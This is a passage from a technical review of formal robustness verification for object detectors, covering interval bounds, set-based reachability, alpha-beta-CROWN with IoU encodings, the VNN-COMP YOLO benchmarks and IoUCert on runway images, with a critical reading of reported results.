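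The limits usually come from plain intervals, the method that certified nothing in the runway tests. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all the leading recent methods of certified training rely on interval bound propagation. It describes each interval by its centre μ and radius r. A layer with weights W and offsets b turns them into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

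where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Large weights of opposite sign can cancel in the centre, but they always add up in the radius.

Suppose two neurons u and v both have the value 10 on the original image, and each may vary by up to 0.5. A network that computes the left edge of the box as 3u − 2v and one that computes it as 0.5u + 0.5v both put the edge at 10, but the radius is 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.5 for the first and only 0.5 for the second. Ordinary training doesn't favor either network on this image, because their outputs are the same. If the other three edges have the same radius as the left one and the true box is 20 pixels wide and high, the worst IoU is 0.56 for the first network and 0.90 for the second.

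A loss function that includes the worst IoU rewards this difference. For a detector with a single box, it could take the form

loss = (1 − λ) · (1 − IoU(G, f(s0))) + λ · (1 − IoUmin),

where IoUmin is the lowest IoU within the computed limits and λ sets the balance between accuracy on the original image and provability. With λ = 0.5 and a perfect box on the original image, the losses of the two networks are 0.22 and 0.05. For classifiers, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes the corresponding calculation with the gaps between the correct class's score and the other scores. Cohen and colleagues argue that their exact IoU limits suit this purpose because they are cheap to compute, which matters when training repeats the calculation for every image.

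Such training could easily stall at the start, because the intervals of an untrained network are often so wide that IoUmin is 0 and the gradient of the loss is zero. Classifier training handles wide intervals by starting with a very small perturbation set and gradually enlarging it, and detector training would probably need to do the same.

Intervals do have an advantage for YOLO-type networks. The logistic and exponential functions in the box formulas always increase, so their values at the two ends of an interval bound them. With an anchor width of 16 pixels, an output tw between 0.12 and 0.32 gives a box width between 18.0 and 22.0 pixels. The bounds become loose when the edges are calculated from the centre and width. If the centre of the box lies between 19 and 21, the left edge lies between 8 and 12 and the right edge between 28 and 32. Taken separately, those ranges permit a width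 of 16, although the width is at least 18. The networks of Cohen and colleagues avoid this by outputting corner coordinates directly.

Nirala and Sarkar applied interval bounds to such a detector in *Towards Certified Object Detectors*, a paper on certified runway detection with YOLO presented at the 2025 International Conference on Image Processing. Brückner and colleagues describe the verifier as "branch-free" interval bound propagation and count the network among the toy models. They say the verifier does not support the multiple prediction grids and anchor-based box formulas of real detectors. The work is therefore a step towards certified YOLO models, but it does not certify one in current use. An interval verifier like this probably depends heavily on how the network was trained, since intervals certified none of the ordinary networks of Cohen and colleagues.

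Applying certified training to a larger detector would take additional training time and produce a network with new weights, so its accuracy on unaltered images would have to be measured again. In classification, certified training usually lowers that accuracy. *Position* (2025), a paper on how little certified robustness implies about security, adds that until very recently certified training techniques worked for only a few kinds of network architecture.

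### Keeping the coordinates linked

Chowdhury, Khandelwal and D'Souza used a more precise description of the possible outputs in *Robustness Verification for Object Detectors Using Set-Based Reachability Analysis* (2025), which they presented at the International Conference on Artificial Neural Networks. Their verifier represents a set of images as an ImageStar, a form that other researchers had developed for image classifiers:

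x = c + a1v1 + … + amvm.

Here c is a central image, v1 to vm are fixed patterns, and the numbers a1 to am can take any values that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A brightness change needs only one pattern, an image with the value 1 everywhere, multiplied by a number between −ε and ε.

A layer of weighted sums transforms the central image and each pattern separately, without losing precision. At a ReLU whose input can be positive or negative, the verifier can split the set in two, as in branch and bound, or keep one set and enclose the ReLU between straight lines, as CROWN does.

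The advantage over intervals is that all four box coordinates remain functions of the same numbers a1 to am. The diagonal shift of up to 3.5 pixels becomes the set of boxes

(10 + 3.5a, 10 + 3.5a, 30 + 3.5a, 30 + 3.5a), with a between −1 and 1.

This set excludes the shrunken box that made the corner test fail, and its lowest IoU is the true 0.52. A verifier gets this bound only if it minimises the IoU over the set itself. If it first computes a separate range for each coordinate, it loses the link between the coordinates and the bound drops back to 0.42.

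The number of patterns limits how far this method scales. Brightness needs one pattern, but independent noise on a 256-by-256-pixel colour image needs 196,608, one for each value that can change, and the verifier has to carry them all through every layer. Brückner and colleagues class this work as toy-scale too, and say neither it nor the verifier of Nirala and Sarkar extends to realistic detectors. They were presenting a competing method, but they did verify anchor-based runway models with millions of parameters.

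## General-purpose verifiers on small detectors and the competition benchmark

The runway methods of the previous section were designed around bounding boxes. Elboher and colleagues instead added layers to the network that check whether the predicted box overlaps the true one enough, so that alpha-beta-CROWN, an existing verifier built for classifiers, could handle a detector. The verifier found hundreds of failures, which the interval methods cannot do, but it proved fewer images safe than the best interval method. Alpha-beta-CROWN also competes in VNN-COMP, the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which includes a task on a much reduced YOLOv2. In 2025 it proved 61 of the 72 YOLO queries, but those queries do not check where the boxes are.

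Alpha-beta-CROWN combines the linear limits of CROWN with branch and bound. The "alpha" part adjusts the slopes of the enclosing lines to make the limits as tight as possible. The "beta" part makes the limits take account of each split. In the earlier example with two neurons, CROWN gave y ≤ 1.5 − 0.25x, which can be as high as 2 when x lies between −2 and 2. In the branch where x ≥ 0, adding 0.25x to the right-hand side never lowers it, so the limit remains valid and becomes y ≤ 1.5. The factor 0.25 is a beta, and the verifier searches for a good beta for each neuron it has split.

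### The overlap test as network layers

A verifier for classifiers checks inequalities between a network's outputs. The IoU is not an output, and computing it requires dividing one varying quantity by another, which most verifiers do not support. Elboher and colleagues avoid the division by rearranging the condition:

IoU > τ ⇔ z > 0, where z = A_I − τ · A_U.

A_I and A_U are the areas of the intersection and the union. The added layers compute z from the predicted box, and z becomes the output that the verifier has to bound. The width of the intersection, for example, is

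max(0, min(right edges) − max(left edges)),

and the network can compute each maximum with a ReLU, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). Minima work similarly.

The ground truth is (10, 10, 30, 30), and box B from the first section is (16, 10, 40, 30). Their intersection runs from 16 to 30 horizontally, so it is 14 pixels wide and 20 high, with an area of 280. The union is 400 + 480 − 280 = 600. With τ = 0.5, z is 280 − 0.5 × 600 = −20, so the box fails. For box A, z is 380 − 0.5 × 420 = 170.

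The encoding computes each area by multiplying a width by a height, both of which depend on the image. Elboher and colleagues write that it needs only subtraction and multiplication by known numbers, but that is true only of the last step. A verifier can enclose the product between planes, much as it encloses a ReLU between lines. For example, if w and h are both at least 16, then (w − 16)(h − 16) ≥ 0, so wh ≥ 16w + 16h − 256. But the extended network is no longer piecewise linear, so fixing every ReLU to on or off does not leave a linear program. Elboher and colleagues' proof of completeness assumes that the underlying verifier always finishes, which is a stronger assumption here than for a plain ReLU network.

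Like the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, the encoding keeps the four coordinates linked, because the verifier can trace z back to the pixels. In principle, the verifier could therefore certify the diagonally shifting box on which the corner test failed.

### From three kinds of failure to two queries

As with the runway detectors, when there is only one object and one predicted box, a missed object and an invented one are the same failure, so a single query, "is z always positive?", covers both. Elboher and colleagues add a second query for mislabelled objects, to check whether the class stays correct. The object is safe if both queries succeed and unsafe if either has a counterexample.

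One query may be much harder than the other, so the algorithm gives both a short time limit and doubles it until it gets an answer. An improved version tries faster methods first. It attacks both properties, then tries to prove both with linear bounds alone, and starts branch and bound only if neither step is enough.

This separation works only for a single box. Suppose the image contains a car, and the detector outputs one box in the right place labelled "bus" and another in the wrong place labelled "car". The position and label queries would both succeed, although neither detection is correct. Extending the method to several objects would require checking position and label together for each box, as well as encoding NMS, which Elboher and colleagues leave to future work.

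### More failures found, fewer images proved

They trained three detectors with the architecture of Cohen and colleagues, which has two or three convolutional layers followed by two or three fully connected ones.

| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Parameters | Correct class | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runways (LARD) | 224 × 224 | 1 | 16.9 million | – | 0.52 |
| Handwritten digits | 90 × 90 | 10 | 2.0 million | 98.4% | 0.864 |
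| German traffic signs | 64 × 64 | 43 | 2.0 million | 83.2% | 0.732 |

The 1,700 experiments on each dataset covered its first 100 images at 17 noise levels. Smaller noise limits gave more proofs. A separate comparison with the interval methods of Cohen and colleagues used an IoU threshold of 0.5 and a time limit of five minutes. CROWN-IBP is a hybrid method that uses intervals for the inner layers.

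| Method | Digits: proved / refuted / unknown | Runways: proved / refuted / unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, interval IoU | 102 / 0 / 578 | 61 / 0 / 659 |
| Intervals, exact IoU limits | 182 / 0 / 498 | 90 / 0 / 630 |
| CROWN-IBP, interval IoU | 207 / 0 / 473 | 235 / 0 / 485 |
| CROWN-IBP, exact IoU limits | 240 / 0 / 440 | 263 / 0 / 457 |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 183 / 240 / 257 | 135 / 259 / 286 |

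Elboher and colleagues emphasise that their method settles about 70% more queries than the runner-up. The whole lead comes from refutations, which the interval methods cannot produce. The best interval method proves more queries on both datasets and takes about a hundredth of a second per query, while theirs takes 2.7 seconds for digits and 1.6 for runways. The comparison omits the strongest method of Cohen and colleagues, full CROWN with exact IoU limits, because it did not support the noise levels in these tests. In Cohen and colleagues' own runway tests, full CROWN had certified far more boxes than the hybrid.

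The runway figures for alpha-beta-CROWN contain an error. They add up to 680 queries, while the other rows add up to 720, and the text gives 434 settled queries where the table gives 394. The row is probably missing 40 proofs or refutations. Even if all 40 were proofs, the total would be 175, still well below 263.

Surprisingly, the verifier with branch and bound proves less than the one without it. The extra layers may loosen the limits on z more than the links between coordinates tighten them, whereas Cohen and colleagues calculate the lowest IoU exactly. The verifier also seems to have done little splitting. If all 257 unknown digit queries had run for five minutes, they alone would have raised the average time to 113 seconds. Either the reported average excludes timeouts, or the verifier often stopped early.

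Running both CROWN-IBP and alpha-beta-CROWN would settle at least 480 of the 680 digit queries. CROWN-IBP proved 240 and alpha-beta-CROWN refuted 240, and the two sets cannot overlap because no sound method can prove a query that has a real counterexample.

Some of the refutations may reveal little about robustness. The runway detector's mean IoU is 0.52, barely above the threshold, so many of its boxes probably fall below the threshold even without noise. Elboher and colleagues do not mention excluding such images. Results for traffic signs at stricter thresholds suggest a similar problem. With a noise limit of 0.0001 (about a fortieth of a grey level, if pixel values run from 0 to 1), the number of proved images fell from 100 at an IoU of 0.5 to 84 at 0.6 and 55 at 0.7. Noise this small hardly changes the image, so most of the lost proofs were probably for boxes that were already too inaccurate.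 At a limit of 0.01, or 2.5 grey levels, the number of counterexamples rose from 4 to 28 and then 58 over the same thresholds.

### A reduced YOLOv2 in VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers since 2020. Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150.

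The developers of alpha-beta-CROWN contributed the YOLO benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the network as a YOLOv2 whose backbone (the layers that extract features from the image) was replaced with a much smaller one. It takes colour images of 52 by 52 pixels, less than a hundredth of the area of the 640-by-640 images that current YOLO models use. For each cell of a 13-by-13 grid, it outputs five candidate boxes with 25 values each, for a total of 845 boxes.

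The developers trained this network on adversarially perturbed images and added an ℓ1 term to the loss, which usually pushes many weights towards zero. Both steps tend to make a network easier to verify, so success here does not carry over to an ordinarily trained YOLOv2. The description gives neither the network's accuracy nor the size of the perturbations. The competition's overview table lists up to 37 million parameters and at most 308 varying inputs, but a 52-by-52 colour image has 8,112 values. The listed figures match the entry for a database benchmark and are probably a copying error.

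The property requires at least one box to keep predicting the same object with a confidence score above a set threshold. Read literally, it is

for every image x in S, there is a box j with confidence_j(x) > θ and class_j(x) = c.

Different boxes may meet the condition on different images, so to refute the property, a tool must find one image on which all the boxes fail. In 2025, four tools solved at least some of the 72 queries, and none found a counterexample.

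| Tool | Main method | Queries proved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | star sets, or sampling | 71 | 98.6% |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | linear limits with branch and bound | 61 | 84.7% |
| NeuralSAT | logical search with limits on the network's values | 52 | 72.2% |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, which track how values depend on each other | 40 | 55.6% |

### How far to trust the competition's proofs

NNV's first place should be interpreted cautiously. NNV can propagate star sets, which Chowdhury and colleagues used for detectors, but it also has a sampling method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues do not state which method it used for YOLO. On a benchmark of 200 image-classification queries, NNV reported 190 proofs while alpha-beta-CROWN found 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 of the proofs conflicted with a counterexample. The official ranking did not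 penalise NNV for these conflicts, but the organisers counted 19 errors when they accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of one millionth.

Nobody found counterexamples on YOLO, so a false proof would have gone unnoticed. The 61 proofs by alpha-beta-CROWN are therefore a safer measure of what worst-case verification achieved. Someone who also wants protection against rounding errors might prefer PyRAT's 40 proofs, since PyRAT's developers designed it to keep its bounds valid despite rounding.

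Another benchmark from the alpha-beta-CROWN team tests for false proofs. All 50 of its queries in 2025 had a hidden counterexample. Alpha-beta-CROWN found all 50, but NeuralSAT falsely reported proofs for 12 queries and another tool, CORA, did so for 18. A "verified" result is only as reliable as the program that reports it, though these errors do not show that NeuralSAT's YOLO proofs are wrong. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

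Counterexamples can be doubtful too. In 2025, the organisers found that rounding differences could make the same image violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe stricter rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A counterexample can now overturn another tool's proof only if it lies exactly within the permitted set and violates the property, without any tolerance, when the organisers run the network themselves.

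The YOLO benchmark was in the extended track in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) and in the 2025 edition. In 2026 it moved to the regular track, which requires votes from at least half of the participants. It kept its 72 queries, with an average time limit of five minutes. Alpha-beta-CROWN won the regular track with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points over 24 benchmarks. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 2,279.

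### Traffic signs and a full-size input

The competition has a second YOLO benchmark, CCTSDB-YOLO, named after a Chinese dataset for traffic-sign detection. Its networks have about 100,000 parameters, and only two input values vary. In 2025, alpha-beta-CROWN and PyRAT both settled all 39 queries, proving 11 and finding counterexamples to the other 28. With so few varying inputs, as with brightness changes, a verifier has little to split, so these results do not suggest that the tools could handle noise that varies freely at every pixel.

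A benchmark network from Collins Aerospace comes closer to production size, with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs, about as many as the 1,228,800 values in a 640-by-640 colour image. It also contains a squaring operation, like the box formula of newer YOLO versions. It may well be a small modern YOLO, but the competition reports do not describe its task. In 2025, the same two tools refuted all six of the benchmark's queries, which does not show that either tool can prove anything about a network with this many inputs.

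Both benchmarks remained in the extended track in 2026. Alpha-beta-CROWN won that track with the maximum of 600 points over six benchmarks, so no tool scored higher on either of these two.

### What a proof about raw outputs leaves out

Brückner and colleagues, who later tested IoUCert on the same YOLOv2, object that such queries do not test the whole detector. The YOLO property applies to the network's raw outputs, before the detector turns offsets into boxes and runs NMS. A successful proof does not rule out three kinds of failure.

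A perturbation can change a box's size without changing its class or confidence. If it raises the outputs tw and th by 0.5, the exponentials in the box formula multiply the box's width and height by 1.65 and its area by 2.72. A box that fitted its object perfectly then has an IoU of 0.37, which counts as a miss by the usual standard, even though the property still holds.

NMS can also delete the box that satisfied the property. In the first section's example, it deleted box A even though A had kept its score.

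Finally, the property does not constrain the other boxes. It holds if one of the 845 candidates still detects the car, even if the remaining 844 all detect pedestrians.

The encoding of Elboher and colleagues has almost the opposite gaps. It checks the box's position, but only for networks that output a single box, so it doesn't deal with competing boxes. Neither approach covers NMS among several objects. One could combine them by computing a value z_j for each YOLO box and requiring some box to have both enough confidence and a positive z_j. This would check position as well as confidence, but it would need 845 copies of the overlap layers and the exponential functions that feed them, and NMS could still remove the box.

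The alpha-beta-CROWN team acknowledges that the benchmark is simplified but argues that it still has multiple outputs and bounding boxes, and calls it "a concrete step" towards verifying complex perception tasks. This is a reasonable argument for using it in a competition, because developers need problems that some tools can solve and others cannot, and in 2025 the four tools' results ranged from 40 to 71. The argument is weaker for "spatial reasoning over bounding boxes", which the team also lists among the challenges of detection, because the property does not restrict the boxes' positions.

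The competition's old file format partly explains such simplifications. It did not support nonlinear conditions, so anyone who wanted one had to build it into the network, as Elboher and colleagues did with the IoU. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows nonlinear operations in the property itself. All the regular benchmarks had a version in the new format in 2026, but the YOLO property stayed the same. A later edition could state the overlap condition directly, although the tools would still have to bound its products and exponentials.

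## IoUCert: worst-case proofs for SSD and YOLOv3-tiny

*VerifIoU* named YOLO models and NMS as the next steps for proofs about runway boxes. In March 2026, Brückner and colleagues took the first of these steps with IoUCert, which proves that the highest-scoring box of an anchor-based detector keeps an IoU of at least 0.5 with its object. They applied it to an SSD with 11.3 million parameters and to YOLOv3-tiny, which has 8.7 million. On images of 128 by 128 pixels, the proof succeeded for YOLOv3-tiny on all 50 test images for brightness changes of up to 0.1, probably about 25 grey levels.

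The runway network of Elboher and colleagues had 16.9 million parameters, so size is not the main advance. But that network had only a few layers and output a single box. The YOLOv3-tiny at 128 by 128 pixels has two prediction grids, of 8 by 8 and 4 by 4 cells, with three anchors per cell, so any of 240 boxes could have the highest score. All the published proofs cover image changes controlled by a single parameter, not noise that varies independently at every pixel.

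### From network outputs to box corners

An anchor-based detector outputs offsets and turns them into a box with nonlinear functions. In the YOLOv3 version that Brückner and colleagues verify, the horizontal centre and the width are

bx = (2σ(tx) − 0.5 + cx) · s
bw = pw · (2σ(tw))²

where cx is the column of the grid cell, s is the cell's width in pixels and pw is the anchor's width in pixels. The detector then subtracts half the width from the centre to get the left edge, and adds it to get the right edge.

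A verifier could enclose each of these curves between straight lines, as CROWN does with activation functions, but this loses precision. SSD and YOLOv2 compute the width with an exponential. For inputs between 0 and 1, the exponential lies between 1 and 2.72, but its tangent at the midpoint falls to 0.82 at the left end. A verifier that used this tangent as a lower bound would have to allow for boxes 18% narrower than any the detector can produce.

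IoUCert avoids the lines by working backwards from the box. All the functions involved are strictly increasing, so each box comes from exactly one set of offsets. "The offset tw lies between these two values" therefore means the same as "the width lies between these two values", with no loss in either direction. Suppose the limits on the offsets put the centre between 19 and 21 and the width between 18 and 22. For the left edge z0 and the right edge z2, this gives

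38 ≤ z0 + z2 ≤ 42 and 18 ≤ z2 − z0 ≤ 22.

The top and bottom edges, z1 and z3, have similar conditions. IoUCert then looks for the lowest and highest IoU among all boxes that satisfy them.

These conditions exclude boxes that would be allowed if each edge had its own range, such as one only 16 pixels wide. If the vertical conditions are the same and the true box is (10, 10, 30, 30), the corner test of Cohen and colleagues gives a lowest IoU of 0.64, and IoUCert gives 0.81. IoUCert can also certify the box that shifts diagonally by up to 3.5 pixels, which failed the corner test with a lowest IoU of 0.42, because IoUCert takes into account that the box keeps its size.

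IoUCert still treats the four offsets as independent. If perturbations widen the box only when they also shift it left, IoUCert has to allow for a wider box shifted right.

### Why 169 boxes are enough

Infinitely many boxes satisfy the conditions, but IoUCert needs to check at most 169 of them. Consider a plane with the left edge on one axis and the right edge on the other. The four limits on centre and width form a tilted rectangle in this plane. Brückner and colleagues use 13 candidate points:

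- the true position of both edges (1 point)
- the corners of the rectangle (4 points)
- the points where one of its four border lines crosses the true left or right edge (8 points)

The vertical direction also has 13 candidates, and 13 × 13 = 169. The algorithm skips any candidate that lies outside the permitted region.

The proof starts with points inside the rectangle, where each edge can move a little in both directions. As long as the boxes overlap, moving an edge towards its true position raises the IoU, and moving it away lowers it. Such a point therefore can't give the lowest or highest IoU unless both edges are already at their true positions.

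Along each side of the border, the box can change in only one way. On two of the sides, it keeps its width and slides. If it extends past the object at both ends, a small slide leaves the IoU unchanged. If it extends past one end and falls short of the other, sliding it towards the object raises the IoU. On the other two sides, the box grows or shrinks around a fixed centre. Brückner and colleagues checked every case and found that, between two neighbouring candidates, the IoU stays constant, only rises or only falls, so its highest and lowest values on that stretch occur at the candidates themselves.

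### Which boxes can win

The detector outputs only its highest-scoring box, and a perturbation may change which box that is. Suppose the score of box P lies between 0.5 and 0.9 over the perturbation set, and the score of box Q between 0.7 and 0.8. Either box could score highest, so the proof has to show that both are good enough. A third box with scores between 0.1 and 0.6 can never score highest, because Q always scores at least 0.7. In general, IoUCert finds the highest of all the lower limits and keeps every box whose upper limit is at least that high.

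It then collects the IoU limits of these candidates. The detector is robust if the lowest limit is at least 0.5, the top score stays above the 0.15 threshold, and the class is correct. The detector fails if even the highest limit is below 0.5. Otherwise the result is unknown, and the verifier splits the problem.

The first section's example shows how splitting helps. Box A fits the object and always scores 0.80, while the score of the badly fitting box B rises from 0.78 to 0.81. Either box can have the higher score somewhere in the perturbation set, so the verifier's first attempt returns "unknown". Suppose it then splits the set and reaches a part where B always scores more than 0.80. The detector must choose B there, and B's IoU is too low, so the verifier has found a real failure.

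IoUCert runs inside Venus, an existing branch-and-bound verifier, as an extra layer at the end of the network. If too many boxes could be selected, it can skip the IoU calculation and split the problem immediately. Brückner and colleagues prove that the method is sound, and that it is complete when combined with branching.

They also had to adapt the bound propagation to YOLOv3's activation function, LeakyReLU(x) = max(αx, x), which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with 0. For an input between l < 0 and u > 0, any line through the origin with a slope from α to 1 is a lower bound. An earlier method always used α. Brückner and colleagues prove that the area between the lower and upper bounds is smallest with slope α if u < |l|, and with slope 1 otherwise. For α = 0.1 and inputs between −2 and 5, slope 1 reduces the area from 15.75 to 6.3. They do not report how much this choice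 of slope speeds up verifying a whole network.

### Results for runway images

The SSD and YOLOv3-tiny models were trained to find runways in LARD images. Brückner and colleagues tested each model on 50 randomly chosen images that it handled correctly without a perturbation. The table shows for how many of the 50 images IoUCert proved robustness at 128 by 128 pixels.

| Limit ε | SSD, brightness | SSD, contrast | YOLOv3-tiny, brightness | YOLOv3-tiny, contrast | YOLOv3-tiny, motion blur |
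|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 45 | 47 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 42 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 30 | 42 | 43 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 14 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 35 | 50 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 49 |

Nearly all the other images have a proven failure. IoUCert settled all but 3 of 5,600 queries within the half-hour limit, not counting a separate test of max pooling. At a brightness limit of 0.1, it took an average of 731 seconds per image for SSD and 191 for YOLOv3-tiny on a computer with a fast consumer graphics card.

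The reduced YOLOv2 from VNN-COMP was much quicker to verify. At a brightness limit of 0.1, it passed on 47 of 50 single-object images, in 24 seconds on average. At 0.3, it passed on 28 and failed on 22. No tool found a counterexample for this benchmark in the 2025 competition, but the competition's property ignores box positions and its perturbations may be smaller.

A YOLOv3-tiny for 64-by-64 images was more robust than the larger version but less accurate. It passed on all 50 images at a brightness limit of 0.3, but its mean AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 86.6%, compared with 98.8% for the larger version. The samples are small, so moderate differences between the models could be due to chance. Even passing on all 50 images is compatible with a true pass rate of 93%.

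### What a brightness limit of 1.0 means

Brückner and colleagues do not give the scale of the brightness parameter. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adding 1.0 to all of them should turn the image white, and subtracting 1.0 should turn it black. Yet 12 images passed, even though no detector can find a runway in a black image.

The contrast results help explain this. *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante et al., 2023) defines a contrast change for Venus as multiplying every pixel value by the same factor. If ε allows factors from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, a limit of 1.0 includes a factor of 0, which makes the image black. This fits the results, since the 64-by-64 model passed on 49 images at a contrast limit of 0.8 and on none at 1.0. The YOLOv3 models therefore seem to fail whenever the image is black. At a brightness limit of 1.0, 12 images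 passed, and 28 with the smaller model, so the brightness set can't have contained the black image.

The most likely explanation is that the verifier lets pixel values leave the normal range. *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2018) describes the original encoding for Venus, which replaces each pixel value p with μp + ν and does not keep the result between 0 (black) and 1 (white). At a limit of 1.0, pixel values could lie anywhere from −1 to 2. A network can still recognise shapes in such an image because the differences between neighbouring pixels remain. For example, a filter that subtracts a pixel of 0.4 from its neighbour of 0.7 gives 0.3, and it gives the same result if the values become 1.4 and 1.7. A real camera would record both of those brighter pixels as 1, and the edge would disappear.

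Pixel values may instead run from 0 to 255, which would make 1.0 a single grey level. This is less likely for the YOLOv3 models, because Brückner and colleagues trained them with the Ultralytics code, which normally scales pixel values to between 0 and 1.

If the first explanation is right, the results for large limits describe images that no camera can produce, and they do not show that the detector withstands overexposure. Even with a limit of 0.1, the proof leaves out some real photographs. For example, if white runway markings are at 240 on the 0–255 scale, a brighter photograph would cut them off at 255, and the proof does not cover that photograph.

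Motion blur doesn't have this problem. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, define its strength z so that 0 leaves the image unchanged and 1 applies the full blur:

new pixel = (1 − z) · old pixel + z · average of the pixels along a short line.

The main tests of IoUCert blur images by averaging pixel values along lines of five pixels, which keeps the values in the normal range. YOLOv3-tiny passed on 49 of 50 images with the blur at full strength, and on 44 to 48 with the blur at other angles.

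As with the runway networks of Cohen and colleagues, an engineer could test every brightness shift of a whole grey level. A limit of 0.1 allows only 51 such images.

### Why tighter limits saved little time

Brückner and colleagues also ran their verifier with the looser IoU limits of Cohen and colleagues. On SSD, the new limits narrowed the range of possible IoU values by more than half. Where the old range was wider than 0.5, the new limits would have made further splitting unnecessary for more than 95% of the boxes. However, across all the SSD and YOLOv2 tests that needed a meaningful amount of splitting, the total running time changed by at most about 5% in either direction.

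One reason is that the 95% figure comes from a sample of all boxes, most of which cannot win and so do not affect the result. Splitting also narrows the ranges for both methods, so after a few splits the looser limits are often good enough.

The other reason is the time each subproblem takes. At a brightness limit of 0.1, the new method examined 2,027 subproblems for the 50 SSD images, and the old one examined 2,103. Each took about 18 seconds, most of it probably spent propagating bounds through the network. Avoiding 76 subproblems saved about 1,370 seconds, but the new method took about half a second longer per subproblem on average, which added about 1,000 seconds. The net saving was 7 seconds per image, or 1%.

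The 169 points therefore contribute little to IoUCert's success, at least on SSD and YOLOv2. The paper has no such comparison for YOLOv3. The more important factors are probably the branching, the choice of one-parameter perturbations, and networks that suit the verifier.

### Average pooling and a single box

The original YOLOv3-tiny and SSD shrink the image with max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small group. Brückner and colleagues replaced it with average pooling. An average is linear, so a verifier can carry bounds through it without loosening them, whereas it has to approximate a maximum with linear bounds above and below. The change lowered the 64-by-64 model's mean AP at an IoU of 0.5 only slightly, from 86.9% to 86.6%.

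The effect on verification was much larger. With average pooling, all 50 images passed at a brightness limit of 0.3, in 56 seconds on average. With max pooling, 15 passed, 2 failed and 33 timed out after half an hour. At 0.5, no image passed with max pooling and 45 timed out. The good results therefore apply to modified detectors, and someone who already has a YOLOv3-tiny with max pooling would need to retrain it with average pooling.

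The images are also easier than a pilot's view. Many LARD images show a distant runway, which would almost vanish at 64 by 64 pixels, so Brückner and colleagues cropped them to make the runway at least 10 pixels in size. A landing system would first have to know where to crop. Certified IoU also dropped for distant runways in the landing approach that Cohen and colleagues followed.

IoUCert assumes one object per image and replaces NMS with selecting the highest-scoring box. Brückner and colleagues argue that this loses no generality for a single object, but that is only partly true. NMS always keeps the highest-scoring box, so a certificate also rules out a missed or mislabelled object in the same detector with full NMS. But NMS may also keep a second box, for example on a motorway next to the airport. IoUCert would still certify that image, even though the output is wrong by the paper's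 own definition, which requires as many detections as objects.

### One parameter or one per pixel

Neither the main tests nor the appendices cover independent pixel noise, the usual perturbation in classifier research. Robustness to this noise is far harder to verify than robustness to brightness changes, for two reasons.

The first arises in the network's first layer, where each neuron computes a weighted sum of pixel values, with weights w1, w2 and so on. A brightness change of up to ε can shift this sum by at most ε · |w1 + w2 + …|, because all the pixels move together. Independent noise of the same size can shift it by ε · (|w1| + |w2| + …), because an attacker can raise the pixels with positive weights and lower the others. For a filter that detects thin lines with the weights −1, 2 and −1, a brightness change of 0.1 has no effect, while noise of 0.1 can shift the result by 0.4. The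 wider ranges then loosen the limits in every later layer.

The second difference is that splitting the input range is practical for brightness changes but not for separate changes to every pixel value. Halving a brightness range ten times gives 1,024 pieces, each about a thousandth as wide as the original. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values, and halving the range of each just once would give 2^49,152 pieces. A verifier can split on undecided neurons instead, but a large network may have very many of them.

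In earlier tests, Venus proved the key-point network of Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues robust on 16 of 20 images at a brightness limit of 0.05, but on none with noise of 0.001. With noise, it found counterexamples for 8 images and reached the three-hour limit on the other 12. The network is therefore more fragile to noise, and its robustness to noise is harder to determine. The results also depended heavily on how many pixels the noise could change. When the noise could change only tiny neighbourhoods around the key points, Venus proved the network robust on every image even at 0.01, but with neighbourhoods of size 64 it did so on none.

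A classifier for obstacles near an aircraft gave similar results. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) used Venus on colour images of 255 by 255 pixels. With noise of 0.0001, all 20 images passed, taking about 42 minutes each. With noise of 0.001, or a quarter of a grey level, 6 passed and 12 remained undecided after two hours. This suggests that IoUCert might be able to verify its runway detectors against noise of a fraction of a grey level, but no one seems to have published that test.

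Blur allows a more direct comparison because researchers have described it in both ways. An older method let each pixel vary independently between the lowest and highest values in its neighbourhood. This covers every possible blur of that size, along with many images that no blur could produce. Brückner and Lomuscio found that the older method could not prove anything about their classifiers, but their one-parameter version proved most of the properties for weak blur over small areas.

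Real images usually contain several changes at once, such as a brighter sky and sensor noise. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) criticises current verifiers for treating blur and independent noise separately, and proposes a method that combines them for classifiers. Noise and brightness are easy to combine in principle. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues added one input to a network that shifts all the pixels together, while each pixel also varies within its own small range. They could not do the same for noise and contrast, because contrast multiplies the pixel values and their verifier handles only linear operations. Their network was small, with about 8,000 ReLUs and grey input images of 32 by 32 pixels, but the analysis of noise and brightness still timed out on 48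 of 1,145 images, with up to 80 hours allowed per image.

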